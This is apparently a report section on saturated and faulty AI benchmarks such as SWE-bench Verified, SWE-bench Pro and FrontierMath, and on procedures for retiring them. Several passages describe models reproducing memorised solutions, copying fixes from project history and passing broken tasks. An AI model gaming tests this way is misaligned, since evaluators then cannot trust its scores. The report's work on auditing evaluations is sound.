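Saturation can be good news. If a benchmark is a valid test of a task and the leading models all score near its ceiling, the task may be solved. Confirming this takes evidence from outside the benchmark. One check is to write new questions of the same kind. If the models do much worse on them, leaked answers or training aimed at the old questions probably explain the high scores. If the models do equally well on the new questions but fail at the task in actual use, the benchmark was testing something else.

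### Whether scores change anyone's decisions

Akhtar and colleagues measured what could be learned from scores. To find out what people did with scores, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024. Eight worked in research, eight on products or investment, and three in policy.

All of the practitioners used benchmarks to compare models, but a bad score affected decisions more than a good one. A research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. A scientist working on a product described colleagues staying late to fix a model whose scores had dropped before a release. A good score did not get a product launched, and the same scientist became nervous when anyone suggested that a good score should be enough.

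This suggests that a saturated benchmark can still be somewhat useful inside a company. If every recent version of a model scores 97%, the company can't use the benchmark to pick the best version, but it can tell that a new version scoring 85% has a problem. The published score is much less useful to a customer, who sees 97% from every developer.

In academic research, a score alone could decide an outcome. One participant said that a paper whose method didn't beat the benchmark would not get published. Product and policy staff usually wanted to know whether a model was good enough for a particular job, which they could rarely tell from public benchmarks. One engineer asked what a score of 70% to 80% on legal questions meant when nobody had said how well lawyers would do. Hardy and colleagues also cite a study of five AI tools at a US hospital, none of which met the expectations raised by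 their measured accuracy.

Several participants had built private tests for their own uses, and others relied on people trying out the model. A doctoral student said researchers used certain benchmarks "because everyone uses them", much as some doctors order a test because a colleague expects it. A venture capitalist compared public benchmarking to propaganda.

Benchmarks had some use for the people interviewed. The researchers sorted the transcripts into short passages by subject. In 10 passages somebody described basing a decision directly on a benchmark result, in 14 the result had influenced a decision, and in two it had made no difference. These are counts of remarks, and many may concern small decisions such as adjusting some code. One software developer said he had never seen anyone launch a model, or hold one back, because of a benchmark. This seems to conflict with the engineer's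 "hammer blow", so practice probably varies between companies.

Hardy and colleagues interviewed only 19 people, so their study can't show how common any of this is. They recruited partly through recommendations from earlier participants, nearly all participants were men, and few had decided against using benchmarks. Participants may also have understated their trust in a single number to seem shrewd. A stronger study would compare the choices that similar teams made with and without a benchmark's results, as trials of medical tests compare patients with and without the test.

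### A procedure for retiring benchmarks

San Joaquin and colleagues propose seven reasons for deprecating a benchmark, by which they mean no longer using it to evaluate models. Full deprecation ends use of the whole benchmark, while partial deprecation replaces it with a corrected version. The last column gives the remedy they usually recommend for each reason.

| Ground | Example or meaning | Usual remedy |
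|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Scores are near the ceiling | None given |
| Contamination | Models have memorised the answers | Remove the leaked items |
| Statistical bias | A model scores well by always giving the commonest answer | Rebalance the items |
| Many annotation errors | The answer key is often wrong | Correct or retire, depending on the extent |
| Task obsolescence | The task is solved or no longer matters | Retire |
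| Invalidated assumptions | The task no longer resembles real use | Retire |
| Semantic drift | Words or labels have changed meaning | None given |

The procedure has three phases. In the assessment phase, the benchmark's creators or an outside body decide whether any of the grounds apply. In the reporting phase, they publish their reasons, a timetable, any alternatives and advice on how to interpret old scores. In the notification phase, they announce the decision where the benchmark first appeared, mark it in catalogues and warn its main users directly. Two sample reports describe real flaws in SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, but use invented dates. One gives users three months' notice and the other gives six.

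An outside body matters because a benchmark's creators may have moved on or run out of money, or may want to protect their earlier work. San Joaquin and colleagues add that AI companies have little reason to give up a benchmark on which their models look good, and that changing benchmarks breaks the comparison with earlier claims. Under their proposal, a government agency or industry group could publish its own list of deprecated benchmarks, and creators could appeal to independent experts. They suggest that the EU's AI Office, which helps enforce the AI Act, could do this for tests of dangerous capabilities and require developers to update their model cards.

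San Joaquin and colleagues set no thresholds for how many wrong answers are too many or how close to the ceiling counts as saturated, so most of the hard decisions remain matters of judgement. Two reviewers who accept that 6.49% of MMLU questions are faulty could still disagree about whether to repair the exam or abandon it. San Joaquin and colleagues describe their criteria as "soft" guidance that would develop through precedents, like case law. That could work if somebody recorded the decisions and their reasons, which the proposed lists would do.

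The lack of a remedy for saturation is a bigger gap, since a growing number of benchmarks are likely to saturate. The right response depends on the cause. If the task is solved, people can retire the benchmark and say so. If the benchmark has too few questions to separate the models, adding more may be enough.

None of the seven grounds is about whether anyone uses the results. A benchmark could have none of these faults and still change no decisions, and routine tests before cataract surgery failed in this way. The assessment phase could also include asking a benchmark's users what they have done differently because of it, which would take little extra work.

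San Joaquin and colleagues also suggest that regulators discourage the use of deprecated benchmarks, possibly by keeping models off the market if developers test them on one. That seems too harsh, because it could penalise a developer for publishing an extra result even if the developer had also run better tests. Requiring a clear warning beside any score from a deprecated benchmark would do less damage.

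### Withdrawn image datasets that stayed in use

Researchers have tried to withdraw some widely used datasets, mostly because of ethical objections. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) studied what happened to two of them. MS-Celeb-1M was a Microsoft collection of about 10 million photographs of faces, and DukeMTMC contained camera footage of people on the Duke University campus. Critics objected that the people in them had not consented, and the creators took both down in April 2019.

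Peng and colleagues checked a 20% sample of the papers that cited these datasets or others derived from them. Among papers published in 2020, they found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC, including uses of the derived datasets. If the sample was representative, the full totals were about 270 and 365. Some of the researchers who used the datasets had probably started work before the creators withdrew them. Peng and colleagues will also have missed some uses, because they could not identify every derived dataset.

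Copies and derived datasets explain much of the continued use. Peng and colleagues found that 72 of the 73 uses of DukeMTMC were of datasets derived from it, and that two of these datasets were still available with images from the original. The original MS-Celeb-1M remained available on file-sharing sites. Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, reported that papers using DukeMTMC or its derivatives had appeared at some of the field's most prestigious conferences, so peer reviewers had accepted them.

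The creators of these datasets also gave users little reason to stop using them. Luccioni and colleagues examined six datasets that their creators had withdrawn or altered, and found that three had disappeared from their websites without explanation. Microsoft told a newspaper that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because "the research challenge is over". Only the creators of Tiny Images, a collection that included offensive labels, asked researchers to stop using the data and delete their copies.

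Luccioni and colleagues proposed a public report for each dataset withdrawal, a permanent identifier for every dataset and a central register that researchers could check. They also wanted conferences to require authors to confirm that they had not used withdrawn data. San Joaquin and colleagues later adapted much of this for benchmarks.

Progress since then looks patchy. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) shows that the Tiny Images page on Papers with Code, a catalogue of research, carries a warning that the dataset "should not be used". But it reports that withdrawn datasets still appear in peer-reviewed papers. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) calls them "zombie datasets" and warns that they can also survive inside other datasets.

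Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) reports a similar recent case in medicine, in which the data-sharing site Kaggle took down a faulty collection of images after a journal complained about copyright. Journals have retracted several papers that used problematic Kaggle datasets, but more such papers have since appeared. Researchers can't tell from a copyright removal that the data are unreliable.

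Benchmarks may be easier to retire than these datasets. San Joaquin and colleagues argue that a developer can run a replacement benchmark on an existing model straight away, whereas replacing training data means retraining the model. Researchers could also still get good technical results from the face datasets, since the objections to them were ethical. A benchmark that no longer distinguishes between models should be less tempting to keep using.

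But technical faults don't reliably end a dataset's use either. The researchers who found duplicate images in CIFAR replaced them and published a corrected version, ciFAIR. Luccioni and colleagues report that other researchers kept using the original, and blame scattered copies and poor communication. Researchers probably also stayed with CIFAR because they couldn't compare ciFAIR scores directly with years of published results.

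## AI evaluations that were retired, repaired or kept

In a fictional sample report, San Joaquin and colleagues advised users of the coding benchmark SWE-bench to switch to a corrected version, SWE-bench Verified. By then, developers were already using the corrected version widely. Less than a year later, OpenAI, which had helped make SWE-bench Verified, stopped using it.

### SWE-bench Verified

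Each SWE-bench problem comes from a bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report or request, along with the code as it was before anyone addressed it, and writes a change to the code. The change passes if it satisfies tests the model cannot see, including tests written for a human programmer's solution.

Many of the original SWE-bench problems were unfair because their tests demanded things that the problem descriptions never mentioned. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 problems and kept 500 for a new version, SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, the same system, Agentless, scored 16% on the original benchmark and about twice that on the new one.

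On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the corrected benchmark, and explained the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were the models' fault, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

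In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests required a function name that wasn't in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the description had left out. In one case, a programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests covered all three even though the description mentioned only one.

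The 59.4% applies only to the hard problems that OpenAI chose to audit. To see what the faults meant for the whole benchmark, suppose that no model could fairly pass the 82 faulty problems and that the other 418 were sound. The highest fair score would then be

ceiling = 1 − B / N = 1 − 82 / 500 = 83.6%

where B is the number of faulty problems and N is the total. The best model was only 2.7 points below this ceiling. Chance alone produces differences of about 2.4 points between two independent scores in this range, so a better model could hardly have shown that it was better.

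OpenAI also found that models remembered some of the answers. It gave its model GPT-5 the problems and their solutions, and had it try to draw the same details out of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce some original solutions or the exact wording of some problems. OpenAI doesn't report how many problems each model remembered. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. They are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had gained in six months. Memory may not explain all 31, but in the case OpenAI describes most fully, the model's reasoning referred to a later release of the software.

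OpenAI's audit examined only problems that its model tended to fail, so it could find tests that were too strict but hardly any that were too lenient. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from three projects to judge solutions to 95 of the 500 problems. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts, and these four would have rejected many solutions that had passed the tests, which is some evidence that the tests were too lenient. The panel was small, but this is the closest anyone came to checking whether a passing score meant useful work.

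Strict tests therefore made the scores too low, while remembered answers and lenient tests made them too high. Nobody knows which effect was larger.

Other organisations did not follow OpenAI. In June 2026 the benchmark's own website, SWE-bench, still offered it for "reliable evaluation" and ran its leaderboard. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, had earlier judged the error rate relatively low, at 5% to 10%, whereas OpenAI's audit implies at least 16%. According to its *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI still publishes scores but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

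### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. It had checked whether models remembered the answers and found fewer and milder cases than with SWE-bench Verified. It did not report auditing SWE-bench Pro's tests, although faulty tests were one of its two reasons for leaving SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI later published that audit in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, where it withdrew its recommendation and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter checked all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents then ran the tests and read the surrounding code for each of these, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Five software engineers reviewed each flagged task separately and counted 249 (34.1%).

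By this measure the replacement was worse than the benchmark it replaced. The true gap may be smaller, because OpenAI never audited the SWE-bench Verified problems that its model had solved.

The best scores should have raised doubts earlier. The highest pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The model with that top score passed 587 tasks, but only 531 remain after excluding the 200 that the agents and the researcher judged broken. So it passed at least 56 broken tasks. About 30 of the 200 had tests lax enough to accept incomplete work. To pass the others, the model had to guess what the tests checked for, remember the solution or find it somewhere.

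The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history. A forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, describes an independent audit of the whole benchmark. The auditor judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, reported this to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply.

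OpenAI published its retraction on 8 July, the week it released GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. Abandoning a benchmark in the week of a launch gives a developer some control over how people judge the new model. The independent audit and Artificial Analysis's earlier decision make self-interest a less likely explanation here, but OpenAI named no replacement this time and only asked others to build one.

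### FrontierMath

Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of original problems by expert mathematicians, and its hardest group, Tier 4, is research-level mathematics. In May 2026 Epoch posted a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that its own AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and promised corrected scores after human review. The human review found more errors than the notice had suggested. On 12 June Epoch released a second version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The original totals and the percentages in the table are calculated from the counts given there.

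| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

This error rate is higher than the one OpenAI estimated for SWE-bench Pro, but Epoch could repair most of the problems because a mathematical problem usually has one correct answer that an expert can work out. A coding problem can have many good solutions, and its tests have to accept them all.

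Epoch kept the old scores available under the label "v1, old". Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* includes a log of smaller repairs. In one of them, Epoch corrected a problem's wording and ran it again on every model that had scored above 10%, and only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. The test has about 50 problems, so a single faulty one can change a model's score by about two percentage points.

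The repaired Tier 4 lasted three months. On 3 September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra with a reported score of 98%. By 12 September Astra had solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch had declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

"Saturated" has a looser meaning here than in Akhtar and colleagues' study of 60 benchmarks, which required the five best models to be statistically indistinguishable. Tier 4 can no longer show that a model is better than Astra. It can still rank models that score well below Astra, so it may stay useful for some time to people comparing cheaper models.

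Epoch already had a harder benchmark, made up of problems that no mathematician had solved. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe 68 open conjectures that an AI system must prove or disprove in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof. They gave each of five models up to $300 per problem. Astra solved two problems (3%) and the others solved none, so the new benchmark can't yet rank those four models either. Epoch also had AI translate 18 of the conjectures into Lean, and says in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* that the benchmark may contain errors.

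### METR's time horizons

METR kept its best-known measure, the time horizon, but stated an upper limit on it. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes with a 50% success rate. In May 2026 METR said that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and it reported the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours".

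In the terms that Norton and Chambers use for medical practices, METR restricted its test and OpenAI removed one. Restriction suits METR's test because the tasks still work for weaker models, and the older results remain comparable with each other. But the test stops working for the strongest models, where people most want to use it.

### What keeps an evaluation in use

A saturated benchmark can still be good advertising. OpenAI announced its model in *GPT-6 Astra*, which lists scores of 98%, 99.9% and 100% on three benchmarks and says that Astra "saturates" all three. Such scores no longer separate the leading models, but they impress customers. This gives other developers a reason to report the same benchmarks, if only to show that they have caught up.

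The SWE-bench team still runs its leaderboard, whereas Epoch published the faults in its own benchmark, FrontierMath, and declared part of it finished. Epoch had a successor ready, which probably made the declaration easier. Epoch is not fully independent, since it discloses that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems.

Epoch adds benchmarks more readily than it removes them. It says on its benchmarking page that it started with two sets of questions, one in science and one in mathematics, and added harder ones as the mathematics set approached saturation. Older benchmarks can accumulate this way, just as a hospital can adopt a new blood test and keep the old one on the order form.

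Readers also want to compare scores over time, and a repair breaks the series. The Agentless score doubled when the problems changed, so the two results cannot sensibly go on one chart. Organisations that track progress also lose work when a benchmark is replaced. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, had built part of its public dashboard on SWE-bench Pro. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how staff fixed faults in the testing software and checked their set-up by reproducing OpenAI's published score for an earlier model. They would have to repeat much of that work for a new benchmark.

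Company safety policies could be a stronger reason to keep a benchmark in use. OpenAI says its benchmark results inform decisions under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which models need extra safeguards. If such a policy used a benchmark score as a threshold, the company would have to amend the policy before dropping the benchmark. OpenAI doesn't say in either of its audits whether any threshold depended on SWE-bench Verified or SWE-bench Pro.

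Laws are slower to change than company policies. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic calculations). This classification brings extra duties. Models can't saturate or memorise this measure, but it becomes outdated as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing. The Act lets the European Commission change the threshold, and add benchmarks and other indicators, through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects.

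San Joaquin and colleagues rely partly on this power when they propose that the EU's AI Office publish lists of retired benchmarks. But a power to update measures may go unused. Since 2010, the US health secretary has been able to stop Medicare paying for discouraged preventive services, yet Medicare was still paying for them in 2020. Regulators also have a reason for caution that a company doesn't, because they need measuring tools that stay stable, as Akhtar and colleagues point out.

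### A retirement procedure

The medical evidence suggests a five-step procedure, but nobody has tested whether any of the steps helps people give up an AI benchmark.

| Step | Medical finding behind it | Strength of the support |
|---|---|---|
| Set criteria in advance that anyone can check | After one hospital restricted CK-MB, 763 of the 831 remaining orders fell outside the exception that a laboratory result could verify | Weak: one department, and some of those orders were justified |
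| Use a judge with no stake in the result | Doctors' MRI referrals rose by 67% after they gained an interest in a scanner | Good evidence that a stake matters, but not that independent judges do better |
| Name a replacement | CK-MB orders fell by 89% where doctors already had troponin | Moderate: hormone therapy fell quickly without an equal substitute |
| Set an end date and tell the users | Bleeding-time tests at the Utah hospital fell to zero once the laboratory stopped offering them, while clinicians in New England had not heard after three years that Medicare had dropped a rule | Moderate: both findings come from a few sites |
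| Check what was lost | Younger women gave up hormone therapy for hot flushes, a use that the trial had hardly tested | Good: the unintended fall was large and lasted for years |

A benchmark's owner could make a checkable promise to repair or retire it when the best score comes within two standard errors of the fair ceiling calculated above. For SWE-bench Verified, that threshold was a score of about 79%, which the best model passed during the six months before OpenAI's announcement. The rule would therefore have brought the decision forward by a few months at most, and only if somebody had already counted the faulty problems. A fixed date for an audit may matter more than the exact threshold. Akhtar and colleagues also advise creators to set rules for revision and retirement when they design a benchmark, before anyone has a score to protect.

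No judge in these cases was fully independent. OpenAI helped to create SWE-bench Verified, sold models that were scored on it, and then decided whether it should stay in use. Epoch judged the problems in its own mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. In July 2026 Epoch was recruiting a researcher to publish critiques of AI benchmarks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). These critiques could provide the independent judgement that the coding benchmarks lacked, but someone else would have to review FrontierMath.

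Naming a replacement for a retired evaluation can backfire. OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-bench Pro lasted four and a half months, during which others may have invested in a benchmark with more faults than the old one. Surgeons who order a platelet analyser's test instead of bleeding time may be making a similar mistake. Whoever names a replacement should first audit it for every fault that led to the original's retirement.

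The end date is the hardest step to enforce, because nobody can recall copies of a public benchmark. An owner can still close the leaderboard and refuse new entries. If the owner doesn't respond, San Joaquin and colleagues propose letting a public safety institute add the benchmark to its own list of retired tests after a set period.

A developer could keep running an old benchmark privately for a year or so after it stops publishing the scores, to check what was lost. If the old scores showed no problems that the newer tests had missed, the developer would have reason to stop running it. The Utah hospital similarly looked for extra bleeding and transfusions after withdrawing its test.

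### Where the comparison with medicine fails

Nobody has run a trial of an AI benchmark like the trials of routine testing before cataract surgery. OpenAI and Epoch showed that benchmarks contained errors, but they didn't show that anybody made worse decisions because of the errors, or better ones after the repair.

A company could run a small trial of this kind, modelled on the trial of pelvic scans for breech births, in which every woman had the scan but only half of the obstetricians saw the results. The company could score several models on a benchmark, show the scores to half of its product teams and compare how well each team's chosen model worked. Most teams would probably choose the same model with or without the scores, which would dilute any effect, so the trial would need many teams, just as trials of medical tests need many patients.

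Another difference is that a benchmark can be informative when it is new and become uninformative later, whereas routine tests before cataract surgery were probably as useless in 1990 as they were when the trial appeared in 2000. OpenAI says that SWE-bench Verified gave a strong signal at first, so the people who relied on it in 2024 weren't necessarily mistaken. Saturation is therefore more like replacing an older drug with a better one than like a medical reversal. Faulty problems are more like a reversal, because they were there from the start.

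A procedure suited to medicine could be too slow for AI because models change so quickly. One of the sample reports by San Joaquin and colleagues gives users six months' notice. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose by 57 points in eight months, so a benchmark could go from useful to useless during the notice period. It is probably more realistic to give a few weeks' notice, keeping the old scores online as Epoch did.

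Giving up a benchmark is easier than giving up a medical test. If an eye surgeon stops ordering electrocardiograms, an anaesthetist may cancel the operation, whereas OpenAI could stop reporting SWE-bench Verified without anyone's agreement. Doctors rarely gain by dropping a test, but a developer gains by dropping one on which its models do badly, and can usually find real faults in it to justify the decision. The risk of such self-serving decisions is greatest for tests of dangerous capabilities, where a bad result could delay a release. Before dropping one of those, a developer should have to show that another test would give the same warning.

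The case for removal is also weaker than in medicine, because an old benchmark does little harm if nobody advertises it. A low-value blood test can lead to further tests and procedures for a healthy person. The computing time for an old set of questions usually costs far less than for a new benchmark such as FrontierMath Erdős, where the limit of $300 per problem allows up to $20,400 per model.

Old benchmarks can also reveal surprising weaknesses. In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), an Epoch researcher declared a well-known set of graduate-level science questions saturated, but noted that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly failed a question from GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. He thought such failures were useful for countering claims that AI is infallible but had limited practical importance.

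An old benchmark is a less reliable check for lost abilities if the model has memorised the answers. A sudden fall in the score would still reveal a problem, but a steady score would not rule one out, because the model might remember the old solutions after losing the skill to write new ones. Private tests with fresh questions are a better check. San Joaquin and colleagues would also allow researchers and investigators to keep using retired benchmarks, for instance to examine a developer's past claims.
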